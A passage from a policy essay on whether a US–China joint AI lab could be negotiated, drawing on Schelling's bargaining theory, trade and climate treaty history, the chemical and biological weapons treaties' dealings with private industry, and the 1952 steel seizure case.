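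The other remedy is to promise the other side compensation if the companies refuse. Schelling described the right to be sued as an advantage for a corporation, because nobody would lend to a firm that could not be held to its promises. Suppose Washington commits to pay Beijing the equivalent of 30 points if the companies refuse. Beijing's expected gain becomes 0.75(70 − x), and its ceiling returns to 70. Washington's becomes 0.75(x − 40) − 7.5, or 0.75(x − 50), and its floor rises to 50. The split is now 60, which satisfies the Senate. Each side's expected gain is still 7.5, because the larger American share exactly offsets the risk Washington has taken on. This works only if senators look at the headline share and tolerate the guarantee, which Congress would have to fund.

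Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly all international cooperation poses a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating, but they also bargain harder because they will live with the terms for longer. A joint lab's terms would last decades, so by Fearon's reasoning both sides should hold out for better ones. Enforcement would also be weaker than in his model, where states choose whether to cheat, because retaliation may make a president try harder to comply but gives a judge no reason to rule differently.

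### Limits on concessions, delivery and threats

In the example, the Senate minimum restricts what Washington may concede, while the companies' freedom to refuse restricts what it can deliver after it has agreed. A limit on concessions improves Washington's terms as long as Beijing knows about it and it falls inside the range Beijing would accept. A limit on delivery worsens Washington's terms, because Beijing demands more to compensate for the risk that the companies will refuse, and it also shrinks the range within which a limit on concessions can help.

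Being unable to deliver can help a negotiator who is being threatened. Schelling noted that a person who cannot do what an extortionist demands may be safe from extortion, and the secret ballot protects voters partly in this way. If Beijing used threats to try to get OpenAI's models from the US government, a president without the power to seize them would be harder to coerce. In a joint lab, however, Washington is offering the models in exchange for something, so being unable to deliver them weakens its offer.

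Some domestic rules limit a negotiator's threats without restricting what the negotiator can concede or deliver, for example by forbidding a president to impose a tariff or cut off a supply of chips. These rules change the bargain by changing what happens if talks fail.

Suppose Washington can credibly threaten sanctions that would make the no-deal outcome 20 points worse for Beijing and 10 points worse for Washington. Beijing would now accept an American share of up to 90, and Washington would go down to 30. The product to maximise, (x − 30)(90 − x), peaks at an American share of x = 60. If a court then rules that the president has no power to impose the sanctions, the range shrinks back to 40–70 and the American share returns to 55. In general, a threat that would make no deal t points worse for Beijing and c points worse for Washington moves the American share to 55 + (t − c)/2, so losing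 the threat hurts Washington whenever t is larger than c.

This loss brings none of the offsetting leverage that Schelling described. If the Senate insists on 60, Beijing can satisfy it by offering 60, so the Senate's demand puts pressure on Beijing to offer that much. But no Chinese concession would change a court ruling that strikes down a tariff. The ruling only leaves Beijing safer if the talks fail, so Beijing can offer less.

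Schelling's account of threats supports the same conclusion. He observed that once a threat has failed, the person who made it usually has no wish to carry it out, so the difficulty is making it believable in advance, which people do by giving up the power to back down. A rule that forbids the punishment has the opposite effect, because it is a public and legally binding commitment not to punish. Schelling also noted that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim, like a threat to smash an old car with a new one. The formula above may therefore understate what Washington would lose.

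Losing a threat can also turn a Senate that helps Washington into one that blocks a deal. While Washington can threaten sanctions, Beijing will accept any deal that gives Washington up to 90, so a Senate minimum of 75 gets Washington 75. After the ruling removes that threat, Beijing will again accept no more than 70, and the same Senate minimum makes a deal impossible.

A limit on threats could help in one way. Beijing might refuse to join a lab if it expected a later president to use the lab's chips or models against it. Schelling held that a bargain needs binding promises whenever one party's final action is outside the other's control. A law that reliably stopped Washington from cutting off its partner would be such a promise. In the example, it would raise Beijing's ceiling, as a higher chance of company compliance does. But the law would have to restrict Washington's conduct after the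 deal and leave it free to apply pressure beforehand. Courts and legislatures that take away a president's tariff powers seldom make that distinction.

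## Trade and climate talks that test the claim

In the hypothetical bargain over a joint lab, the Senate's minimum terms helped Washington when Beijing knew about them and could still accept them. Researchers cannot easily check whether real negotiators gain this way, because they cannot observe the deal that the same governments would have struck without the limit. Trade talks offer the best substitute evidence because governments hold many of them, legislatures usually have to approve the results, and the terms are easier to compare than those of most treaties.

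### Farm subsidies, 1986–1993

Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, studied two negotiators of nearly equal economic size. In 1997 the EU's economy produced $8.1 trillion and America's $7.8 trillion, and each sent about a fifth of its exports to the other, so if the EU often did well against Washington, its size was not an obvious reason. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier credit the EU's decision rules. The European Commission negotiates for the whole union, but the member governments write its mandate and must approve the result, and for long periods any one of them could in practice block a deal. American negotiators worked under fast track, a procedure in which Congress votes yes or no by simple majority and cannot amend the text.

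Their detailed case is the farm dispute in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that began in 1986. Washington proposed in 1987 that both sides end all farm subsidies by 2000. France and other European Community members wanted to keep theirs, so the European Commission could offer only what the most reluctant government would accept, which was too little for the Americans. Ministers failed to close the round in December 1990 and again a year later.

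In May 1992 the Europeans reformed their farm policy and gave the Commission more room to negotiate. That November, with the Americans threatening a trade war over oilseeds, the Commission agreed at Blair House in Washington to cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 per cent and spending on them by 36 per cent over six years. France had opposed the deal, and French politicians campaigned against it in the elections of March 1993. By September the member governments had agreed to demand "clarification", to watch the Commission closely and to approve the final result by consensus. The Clinton administration gave way and reopened the text. Ernest Preeg, a member of the American delegation, later wrote that the French had significantly watered down the original agreement.

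Clark and colleagues compare two versions of one bargain in this case, rather than scoring success on a scale. The versions were reached a year apart, and the relative size of the two economies hardly changed in between. Under a strict veto there was no deal. When the governments loosened the veto, the Commission reached a deal that suited the Americans. The terms moved back towards Europe's position after France recovered its veto.

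But other things also changed that year. France had a new government, the United States had a new president, and Congress's grant of fast-track authority was due to run out on 15 December 1993. A collapse would have hurt both sides, but this deadline was American and the Europeans knew about it. The deadline probably weakened Washington's bargaining position, because it limited how long the negotiators could hold out without limiting what they could concede.

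The paper also uses figures on Section 301, an American law that lets Washington threaten retaliation against trade practices it considers unfair. Between 1975 and 1993 the United States used it in 75 cases, 20 of them against the EU, and succeeded more often against Japan, Taiwan and Korea than against the EU. In a statistical analysis from Duchesne's doctoral thesis, American success fell quickly as the target's domestic constraints rose.

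The same data suggest another reason for the difference. Adjusted for the size of the economies, the EU and the United States were about equally exposed to a break in trade, while Japan was roughly four times as exposed as the United States and Korea almost sixty times. Korea may simply have had more to lose. Canada was also much more dependent on the United States than the reverse, so the same doubt applies to Clark and Duchesne's earlier argument that a demanding Congress persuaded Canada to accept a free-trade agreement giving the United States most of the gains.

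### Bargaining inside the EU

If constraints at home strengthen a government, the effect should appear when EU members bargain with each other. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, tests this on 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. Researchers interviewed more than 150 experts, who placed each government's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper then compares how close different bargaining models came to the actual outcomes.

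| Model | What it adds to governments' positions | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | How much each government cares about the issue | 19.49 |
| Plain Nash | Nothing | 20.96 |
| Two-level | Constraints from the national parliament | 22.85 |
| Weighted Nash | Voting power | 25.53 |
| Median position | A simple benchmark, with no bargaining | 27.21 |

The two-level model, which adds domestic constraints to the plain Nash model, made worse predictions overall. It did better on the 39 issues that governments had to settle unanimously under one EU procedure, but only by a quarter of a point. The best model treated caring a great deal about an issue as a weakness, because a government that badly wants a settlement concedes more to get one.

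The test does not capture Schelling's argument very well. Schneider and colleagues measured constraint by multiplying the formal powers of each parliament's EU committee by its ideological distance from the government, and then gave constrained governments up to three times the normal weight. Schelling's negotiator gains from a fixed limit on what they can accept, and extra weight does not represent such a limit. Also, in most European countries the government comes from the parliamentary majority, so parliament seldom wants to reject what the government signs.

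Bailer and Schneider (2006) had already found, in their chapter *Nash versus Schelling?*, that two-level models predicted little better than ordinary ones. The best of them combined parliaments' formal powers with ideological differences, while models that relied on ideology alone, or on whether a government had made threats, did badly. The chapter opens with a dispute over a law on chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands opposed letting producers use vegetable fats other than cocoa butter, and Belgium and France, under pressure from their manufacturers, postponed the law for years. The final version still permitted up to six such fats, provided they came from developing countries.

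EU lawmaking is also an unusually cooperative setting. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, explain that member governments seek consensus even when they could outvote someone, because they will need each other's help on later issues. They add that the data include only proposals that ended in a decision, so a constraint tight enough to block a proposal would not appear in them.

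Treaty talks give the conjecture more support. Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that the most successful governments in the negotiations over the EU's Amsterdam Treaty had a hawkish parliament and moderate division at home, while highly divided governments did poorly. The invented bargain followed the same pattern. A merger of AI labs would resemble a founding treaty more than a product rule like the one on chocolate.

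### Fewer agreements

*Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) examines deals that never happen. It compares pairs of countries, drawn from 194 countries between 1950 and 1999, to find what made a pair more likely to form a preferential trade agreement, which gives members better access to each other's markets. It rates each country on an index from 0 to 1 that combines how many institutions could block the executive with how far their politics differed from the executive's. The average was about 0.18 and the maximum about 0.7.

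Moving one country from the average to the maximum cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than half, and moving both cut it by more than three-quarters. These estimates control for trade, distance, alliances, economic size and democracy. The effect was larger for customs unions and common markets, which integrate economies more deeply and impose larger losses on some domestic groups. It was much smaller when the estimates also controlled for fixed differences between countries. One country's coefficient fell from about −1.6 to −0.66, which implies that the same move by that country cuts the chance of an agreement by a little over a quarter.

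Mansfield and colleagues count agreements and do not measure who got the better terms, so their result is compatible with Schelling's. But it suggests that his tactic can also make a deal less likely. In the invented bargain, Washington gained 15 points without a Senate and 20 with a Senate minimum of 60. If the Senate also halved the chance of a deal, the expected gain would fall to 10. Even the best possible minimum, just under 70, would then give an expected gain of almost 15, about the same as having no Senate. If the Senate cut the chance by only a quarter, a minimum of 60 would give an expected gain of 15.

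Veto players can also change what goes into an agreement instead of blocking it. Elsig and Allee (2017), in *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, examined more than a dozen design features of postwar trade agreements and found that domestic veto players systematically influenced what negotiators included.

### Ratification in the laboratory

Experimenters can change the ratification rule and hold everything else constant. In *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour (2011) used a game in which one side proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, nobody gets anything. In some sessions one person responded to the offer, and in others a group of three voted on it without meeting or knowing who the other members were.

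The experimenters varied the number of votes needed. Suppose that each responder would reject a certain offer with probability 0.2. The chance that the offer fails then depends on the rule:

| Rule for the responding side | Chance that the offer fails |
|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% |
| Two of three must accept | 10.4% |
| All three must accept | 48.8% |
| All three must reject | 0.8% |

A proposer who understands this should offer the most when all three must accept and the least when all three must reject to block it. Proposers adjusted their offers as the model predicted, while individual responders voted much the same under every rule. So people can take account of the other side's ratification procedure, at least when they know exactly what it is. Some earlier experiments found no such adjustment, and in one of them proposers learned it only with practice.

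The rule that attracts the best offer is also the most likely to make a given offer fail. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, found a similar drawback in a different game. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one, though members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one.

In theory, the voting result extends to larger bodies. Sethi and Yoo's 2024 model in *Group bargaining* gives a side a larger share when it needs a larger supermajority for ratification. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates this with a treaty between the United States and Mexico that needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators at the time. Mexico could offer terms that favoured Texas over California, but the two-thirds rule limited how much it could gain by dividing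 the states.

### Kyoto

The Senate's two-thirds rule had a much harder test in 1997. The countries that had joined the 1992 UN climate convention had agreed in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate emission limits for industrialised countries and to add no new commitments for developing ones. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Chuck Hagel of Nebraska and Robert Byrd of West Virginia, whom Carter had once sent to Bonn. Senators said the United States should not sign a protocol limiting industrialised countries' emissions unless it also set specific, scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period. They also opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy.

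The resolution did not bind the president, but it was a very clear signal of the legislature's position. In October, Bill Clinton proposed that industrialised countries return to their 1990 emissions between 2008 and 2012, and called for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. The EU wanted a cut of 15 per cent by 2010. Vice-President Al Gore then publicly told the American delegation in Kyoto to show more flexibility, which is nearly the opposite of what Schelling would have advised.

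The delegation came home with a mixed result.

| American aim | What the protocol provided |
|---|---|
| Return to 1990 emissions | A cut of 7 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for the EU |
| Averaging over several years | A five-year period, 2008–2012 |
| Trade in emission allowances | Permitted, with the rules left for later |
| Credit for projects in poorer countries | A new scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism |
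| Limits on all the main greenhouse gases | Six gases, where the EU had proposed three |
| Commitments from developing countries | No new emission limits |

In the last hours of the talks, China, India and other developing countries opposed even an article that would have let them take on limits voluntarily, and the chairman dropped it. The protocol therefore failed the Senate's first condition. Gore said at once that the administration would not submit it for ratification until key developing countries took part. The United States signed in November 1998, but Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and Congress barred the Environmental Protection Agency from spending money to implement it. In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected it, citing the exemption of China and India, the cost to the economy and the 95–0 vote.

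### Did the Senate win the concessions?

American negotiators did not ask for the flexible parts of the text only because of the Senate's vote. The United States had proposed multi-year budgets and emissions trading in a draft of January 1997, six months before the resolution, and American officials had experience of a sulphur dioxide trading scheme at home. The Senate may still have helped them get these provisions, because other governments knew that a rigid protocol would fail in Washington and many wanted the United States to join. The timing does not rule this out, since foreign diplomats hardly needed a resolution to know that a Republican Senate disliked climate treaties.

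Washington also had allies in Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which wanted flexibility too, and in Russia, which stood to earn money by selling allowances because its emissions had collapsed with its economy. The United States produced about 36 per cent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, which gave it leverage regardless of its senators' views.

The national targets are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Australia won permission to raise its emissions by 8 per cent and Iceland by 10 per cent, and Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level. The United States, which had the most publicly hostile legislature, accepted one of the largest cuts. Its 7 per cent cut is almost exactly halfway between the zero Clinton proposed and the 15 per cent the EU proposed, roughly what one would expect if the Senate had had no effect. The State Department argued that about four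 of the seven points came from changes in how gases and forests were counted. Even so, the real cut was up to three points deeper than Clinton's offer, and US emissions were already well above their 1990 level.

Events after Bush's withdrawal suggest another source of leverage. The protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for 55 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, it needed Russia and, in practice, Japan. At talks in 2001 the EU accepted generous credits for carbon absorbed by forests in Japan, Canada and Russia. It had refused a similar American request at The Hague the previous November, when Clinton's negotiators could still point to the same Senate resolution. The EU probably gave way in 2001 because Japan and Russia could now block the protocol by staying out and might plausibly join if they got what they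 wanted. Few Europeans could have expected forest credits to win the 67 Senate votes needed for American ratification.

The resolution's demand on developing countries hurt the talks because it set a minimum that the other side would not meet, like the Senate's 75 in the invented bargain. In that example both governments stop negotiating because they know no deal is possible. The Kyoto negotiators signed an agreement anyway, perhaps hoping that developing countries would meet the demand later. The other governments had accepted flexible rules to secure American participation, but they did not get it.

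### Paris

Negotiators drafted the Paris Agreement of 2015 with this history in mind. In June of that year Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who presided over the conference, told delegates they needed a formula that would avoid Congress, because Congress would reject the agreement. John Kerry, who had voted for the Byrd–Hagel resolution as a senator, led the American side as secretary of state.

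The main danger in the Paris talks was a binding emission target, because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had stated on record, when the Senate approved the 1992 convention, that any later targets and timetables would need the Senate's consent. The Paris Agreement therefore requires each country to prepare a national target, report on it and submit a new one every five years, but does not require countries to meet their targets. A committee reviews compliance but cannot impose penalties. The rich countries' goal of mobilising $100 billion a year went into an accompanying decision outside the treaty text. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". The French hosts had the change to "should" read out as a technical correction.

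The Senate's hostility influenced the Paris text more clearly than it had influenced Kyoto's, and the EU, which had wanted binding targets, had to give way. But China and India did not want binding targets either, so the Americans had support for their position. Paris also went a long way towards the Senate's first demand of 1997, because developing countries put forward targets alongside rich countries. Barack Obama still saw no prospect of 67 Senate votes. Either the senators had come to demand more or the 1997 resolution had never stated their real terms, which is the problem Iida identified with asking ratifiers what they would accept.

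Obama joined the Paris climate accord by executive agreement in September 2016, on the same day as China's Xi Jinping, arguing that existing law let him do what the accord required. Avoiding a Senate vote made it easy both to join and to leave. Trump announced a withdrawal in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020, the earliest date the accord allowed. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later.

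Senate consent alone would not have prevented this. Bush withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2. Binding targets did not keep Canada in Kyoto either, and it left in 2012 rather than buy allowances to cover its excess emissions. Obama lacked the support in Congress that a two-thirds vote in the Senate would have implied. The drafters in Paris had found a way to avoid that vote, but he still needed Congress for the money and the courts for the rules. He promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions, and had paid $1 billion when he left office. His main rule for cutting power-plant emissions rested on an old statute, and the Supreme Court suspended the rule in February 2016, before it could take effect.

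## Two weapons treaties that needed private industry

The climate agreements asked governments to regulate companies at home. A joint AI lab would also let a foreign government see inside AI companies. Two arms control agreements tried something similar, and neither could work unless private American firms opened their plants to foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) banned making and stockpiling poison gas, and the American chemical industry lobbied for it. The other was a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 ban on germ weapons. Drug companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets, and the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001.

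### Why chemical firms wanted the treaty

The CWC covers ordinary factories because many ingredients of poison gas also have commercial uses. Member countries declare the plants that make such chemicals and accept routine inspections of them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site. The United States had proposed challenge inspections in 1984, in a draft that gave no country the right to refuse one.

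In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using poison gas, and for more spending on chemical weapons. Then their public image collapsed. Veterans sued the makers of Agent Orange, a defoliant that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam, and in December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 companies were refusing to sell the Army an ingredient for nerve gas. Helping to write a ban could repair their reputation, which probably explains much of their shift toward supporting arms control.

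It also let them shape the rules. A White House fact sheet from 1997, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, credits industry with helping to draft the procedures for reporting, inspection and protecting confidential information. It also says industry tested the procedures independently. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 193 members had more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity to produce basic chemicals, had backed the treaty for over a decade. The resulting burden was light for most firms. Of about 2,000 companies affected, some 1,800 would only tick a box showing roughly how much they produced, and about 140 would face detailed reports and routine inspections.

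Staying out, however, would have cost money. The CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. This rule was meant to put pressure on rogue states, but it would have applied equally to American exporters if the Senate had rejected the treaty. The CMA estimated that $600 million of sales a year were at risk.

### The companies that objected

Not every firm agreed. The US Business and Industrial Council, representing about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, argued in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of a Senate hearing on 15 April 1997, that small firms, unlike large ones, could not absorb the paperwork. Sterling Chemicals said preparing for one inspection would cost $200,000 to $300,000 or more. Yet if each of the 140 firms spent $300,000 once, the total would be $42 million, while $600 million of sales at an assumed profit margin of 10 per cent would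 earn $60 million every year.

Company size does not explain the split well either, since a third of the CMA's members had sales below $100 million. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, gave a better explanation. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene can buy or license the process, and much of it is published. They therefore compete on scale, location and the cost of raw materials, and lose little when an inspector looks around. Dixie made small batches of speciality chemicals by methods it had developed itself and did not sell. An inspector watching one of its reactors would learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and purification method, and Dixie's advantage in that product would be "gone forever".

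Some evidence supported the fear. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, described mock inspections at two chemical plants. At one, investigators could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, soil and water from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of how the plant made it.

William Reinsch of the Commerce Department answered that the government would screen the inspectors and negotiate ground rules for each site with the firm's help. He expected about 40 routine inspections of American plants a year. Some objectors had also misjudged how far the rules applied to them. Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings, said he would not go ahead with an expansion that would have created a couple of hundred jobs. But the reporting rules exempted plants that make plastics and did not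 cover firms that only use organic chemicals. His company could have faced only a challenge inspection, and Reinsch expected few of those.

### The Senate's conditions

Industry's support had not been enough in 1996. That September Bob Dole, then running for president, wrote to senators warning of "illusory" arms deals, and the White House withdrew the treaty before a vote. The arms control analyst Smithson recounts in *Still Rudderless* that Dole came out in favour just before the Senate voted on 24 April 1997. The treaty passed by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and took effect five days later.

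The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), according to the *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Clinton, 1997). The CWC does not allow reservations to its articles, so the Senate could not demand changes to them as it might with another treaty. Its resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997) instead made the conditions binding on the president, although the treaty's other members had never agreed to them.

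One condition required officials to get a warrant if a company refused to let inspectors in. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, they would need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Bailey had explained that criminal warrants might be hard to get because a country demanding a challenge inspection did not have to supply evidence, and could wait until 12 hours before the inspectors landed to name the exact site. A judge might therefore have no basis for a warrant. This was still untested in mid-1999, as no country had yet demanded a challenge inspection.

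Another condition barred inspectors from sending samples out of the United States for analysis. It protected firms against the kind of leak seen in the mock inspections, but samples can provide the strongest evidence of an illegal weapons programme. In October 1998, Congress passed the law implementing the treaty, which included the ban and two further exemptions. Smithson describes their effects as of mid-1999.

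| Subject | What other members expected | What the United States did | Reaction abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Analysis at independent laboratories abroad | Samples may not leave the country | Two countries said they would copy the ban |
| Challenge inspections | No right of refusal | The president may refuse one that "may pose a threat" to security | Untested |
| Mixtures containing the least restricted listed chemicals | Plants declare mixtures above 30 per cent | Plants declare mixtures above 80 per cent | Smithson expected imitation |
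| List of industrial plants | A full declaration soon after joining | Nothing filed after two years | Italy, China, France and Germany, among others, threatened to stop inspections at home |

Smithson wanted strict inspections and relied partly on anonymous interviews, and two years is a short trial. There is also stronger evidence that other countries followed the behaviour of American officials than that they followed the Senate's conditions. At weapons depots, for instance, Russia and South Korea repeated almost word for word the American reasons for letting inspectors mark and sample fewer munitions.

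The chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions, and its representatives had informally agreed to the 30 per cent threshold that Congress raised to 80. So a government can fall short of its treaty obligations even when the companies are willing, and a joint lab would face the same risk after OpenAI had signed.

In the invented bargain over the American share of a lab, a Senate minimum helped Washington because Beijing knew about it before agreeing. But the Senate set its conditions on the CWC more than four years after the United States signed in January 1993, too late to win concessions in the text. The conditions reduced what Washington delivered, and other members could respond only by delivering less themselves.

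### The protocol on germ weapons

The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no formal system for checking compliance. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, traces the attempt to add one in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). In 1991 George H. W. Bush's administration blocked talks because it thought no international body could verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared this doubt but concluded that declarations and visits could still deter cheating, and talks began in 1995.

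Many delegations wanted to copy the CWC. Drug and biotechnology companies feared that visits would expose their trade secrets, although their associations had supported the chemical treaty. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, described the danger in a speech that the State Department's news service published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Washington File, 2001). A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profit, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. This information looks innocent and is in plain view. A company could cover things up during a visit, but a competitor or a hostile government could then ask what it was hiding, and the company might have to disclose the secret to clear its name.

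American negotiators got much of what they wanted on these points. Washington accepted random visits to declared sites on the understanding that the visits would make a country's activities more open but would not check its declarations. The compromise text the chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented in March 2001 called them "transparency visits". It included procedures for withholding information unrelated to weapons, and several of the protections Washington had demanded for its biodefence research, which aims to defend people against germ weapons. Tóth also largely sidestepped a demand from Iran, China, India and Pakistan to abolish the Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials.

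On 25 July 2001 Mahley rejected the text anyway. The Arms Control Association reported that he would not support it "even with changes" or endorse further talks. He argued that the relevant American sites numbered in the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and changed often, so no list could be complete. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any sizeable biological facility could make weapons. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen sites from a list that was itself nearly random, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

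Biodefence posed a similar problem. Narrow declarations would let a cheating country hide its weapons work in places it did not have to declare, while declarations wide enough to prevent this would expose secret American research. Mahley said the United States had the most at risk, because its programme was the most extensive that any country had described in the talks.

Mahley also brought up the Senate. His delegation had told the others for years what it needed for ratification, and Tóth's text still violated some of those requirements. He admitted that other governments could in theory abuse the provisions he wanted. Pakistan was already making its support depend on a right to refuse challenge investigations on national security grounds, much like the right Congress had given the American president in 1998. Ward does not say whether Pakistan had the American law in mind, but its demand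 was the kind of imitation Smithson had feared.

### Companies' secrets and the government's own

The Washington Post's *U.S. kills germ warfare pact* (2001) attributed the rejection to risks to American commercial concerns and national security. The companies' fears played a part, but several facts suggest they were not decisive.

The American government refused to negotiate in 1991, before there was any text that could threaten a drug company, so its doubts came before the companies' fears. Ward describes the later split among American officials as a dispute over verification, in which one faction wanted the chemical weapons treaty's model and another wanted limited declarations and strong challenge investigations. The companies' fears also cannot explain why the talks ended when they did, since the companies already had those fears under Clinton, whose officials kept negotiating. In 2001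 a new administration reviewed the policy and ended the talks.

Mahley's argument also implied that no concession by the companies could have made the protocol meet the government's standard. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information. But the government had chosen that standard, and Clinton's officials had been willing to accept an agreement that fell short of verification. Washington File (2001) reported that the former ambassador James Leonard took a similar view in testimony to Congress two weeks before the rejection. He acknowledged the protocol's flaws but thought that completing it would still make the United States safer.

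Mahley was defending a decision, and may have found trade secrets easier to talk about than secret laboratories. Ward's account supports the broad outline of his case, but Ward had also served on the American side and wanted to spread the blame.

Ward thinks the talks would have collapsed even without Mahley's speech. Russia wanted definitions that could have sheltered illegal work, and on 4 May 2001 a group including China, Pakistan and Iran asked to go back to the earlier, unfinished draft. Any one country could block an agreement. But Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that, in the two days before Mahley spoke, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states involved backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. China and its allies had attacked the chairman's drafts of earlier treaties, won some concessions and then let the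 treaties go through. Because the United States rejected the text, none of them had to show whether they would do so again.

### What would carry over to AI companies

Chemical firms weighed what an inspector could learn against what they would lose if their governments stayed out of the treaty, and trade rules penalized exporters in countries that did. Neither Mahley nor Ward mentions a similar penalty for drug companies whose governments stayed outside the biological protocol, so those companies had almost nothing to gain from accepting visits. Drug makers do not seem to have objected to arms control as such, since they supported the CWC, which asked little of most of them.

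Taking part early seems to have helped the chemical firms, but its effect is hard to separate from their other motives. Companies that already wanted a treaty had good reason to send people to help write it. The CMA could also speak for firms that had little to lose if their secrets got out. If most of the industry had been like Dixie Chemical, the same invitation to help might have produced a list of reasons to abandon the treaty.

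AI companies resemble Dixie more than the ethylene makers because their most valuable assets, model weights and training methods, are mostly secret. A joint lab would also demand more than either treaty did, because companies would have to share secrets with rivals deliberately rather than risk an inspector learning one by accident. None of the CWC's safeguards, such as agreed ground rules for each site, a veto over particular inspectors or a ban on removing samples, makes sense when the partner is supposed to learn the secrets.

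The comparison could change if AI secrets lose their value quickly. A company whose rivals will match its model within months, as DeepSeek did with r1, would be more like a bulk chemical producer, which competes on the size of its plant. It might accept a lower price for its methods, but Beijing would also have less reason to pay for them.

A penalty for staying out would be harder to arrange than it was for chemicals. American exporters feared the CWC's trade rules because many of their foreign customers lived in countries that had joined. A lab run by two governments would have no similar group of member countries, and American AI companies that already turn away Chinese users have little Chinese business to lose. To create a comparable penalty, other countries would have to agree to buy advanced AI only from the joint lab or from firms it licensed. Goldstein and Salib's proposal does not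 include such a rule or give the companies a role in writing the terms.

Because there are only a few leading AI developers, they would be easier to find and watch than biological laboratories, but each company would also have more power. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed broad support from an industry, and the Senate could approve it even though the companies Dixie, Sterling and Spears objected. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would need OpenAI to take part, because the other American developers could not supply its models.

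A company's consent might not be enough, because the American government has secrets of its own. It had little left to protect in chemical weapons. According to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Congress ordered the destruction of the older American stockpile in 1985. In 1991 George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical weapons once the treaty took effect. The government had more to protect in biodefence, and the same would be true of military AI. It buys models for military use from the same firms, so a Chinese researcher at the joint lab could learn about the strengths and weaknesses of systems that the Pentagon relies on.

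The government's existing powers of entry, such as warrants under the CWC, would be of little help against an unwilling AI company. A judge's warrant lets inspectors search a plant for evidence of a banned weapon, but the owner keeps the plant and its methods, though the inspectors may remember some of what they saw.

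## Whether Washington could take or buy control of an AI company

If OpenAI's directors refused to join a lab that a president had promised Beijing, the government could try to seize the company or buy a controlling stake. Two Supreme Court cases set most of the limits on seizure. In both, a president acted without a vote in Congress during a foreign emergency, and only one of them won.

### The steel mills

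In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger American troops, so a few hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The order, which FindLaw reprints with the Supreme Court's opinion, left the companies' managers in charge and let the companies keep paying dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress took no action.

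The companies sued, and on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Annenberg Classroom gives the vote as 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, let presidents take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief may take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. He added that Congress could have authorised the seizure.

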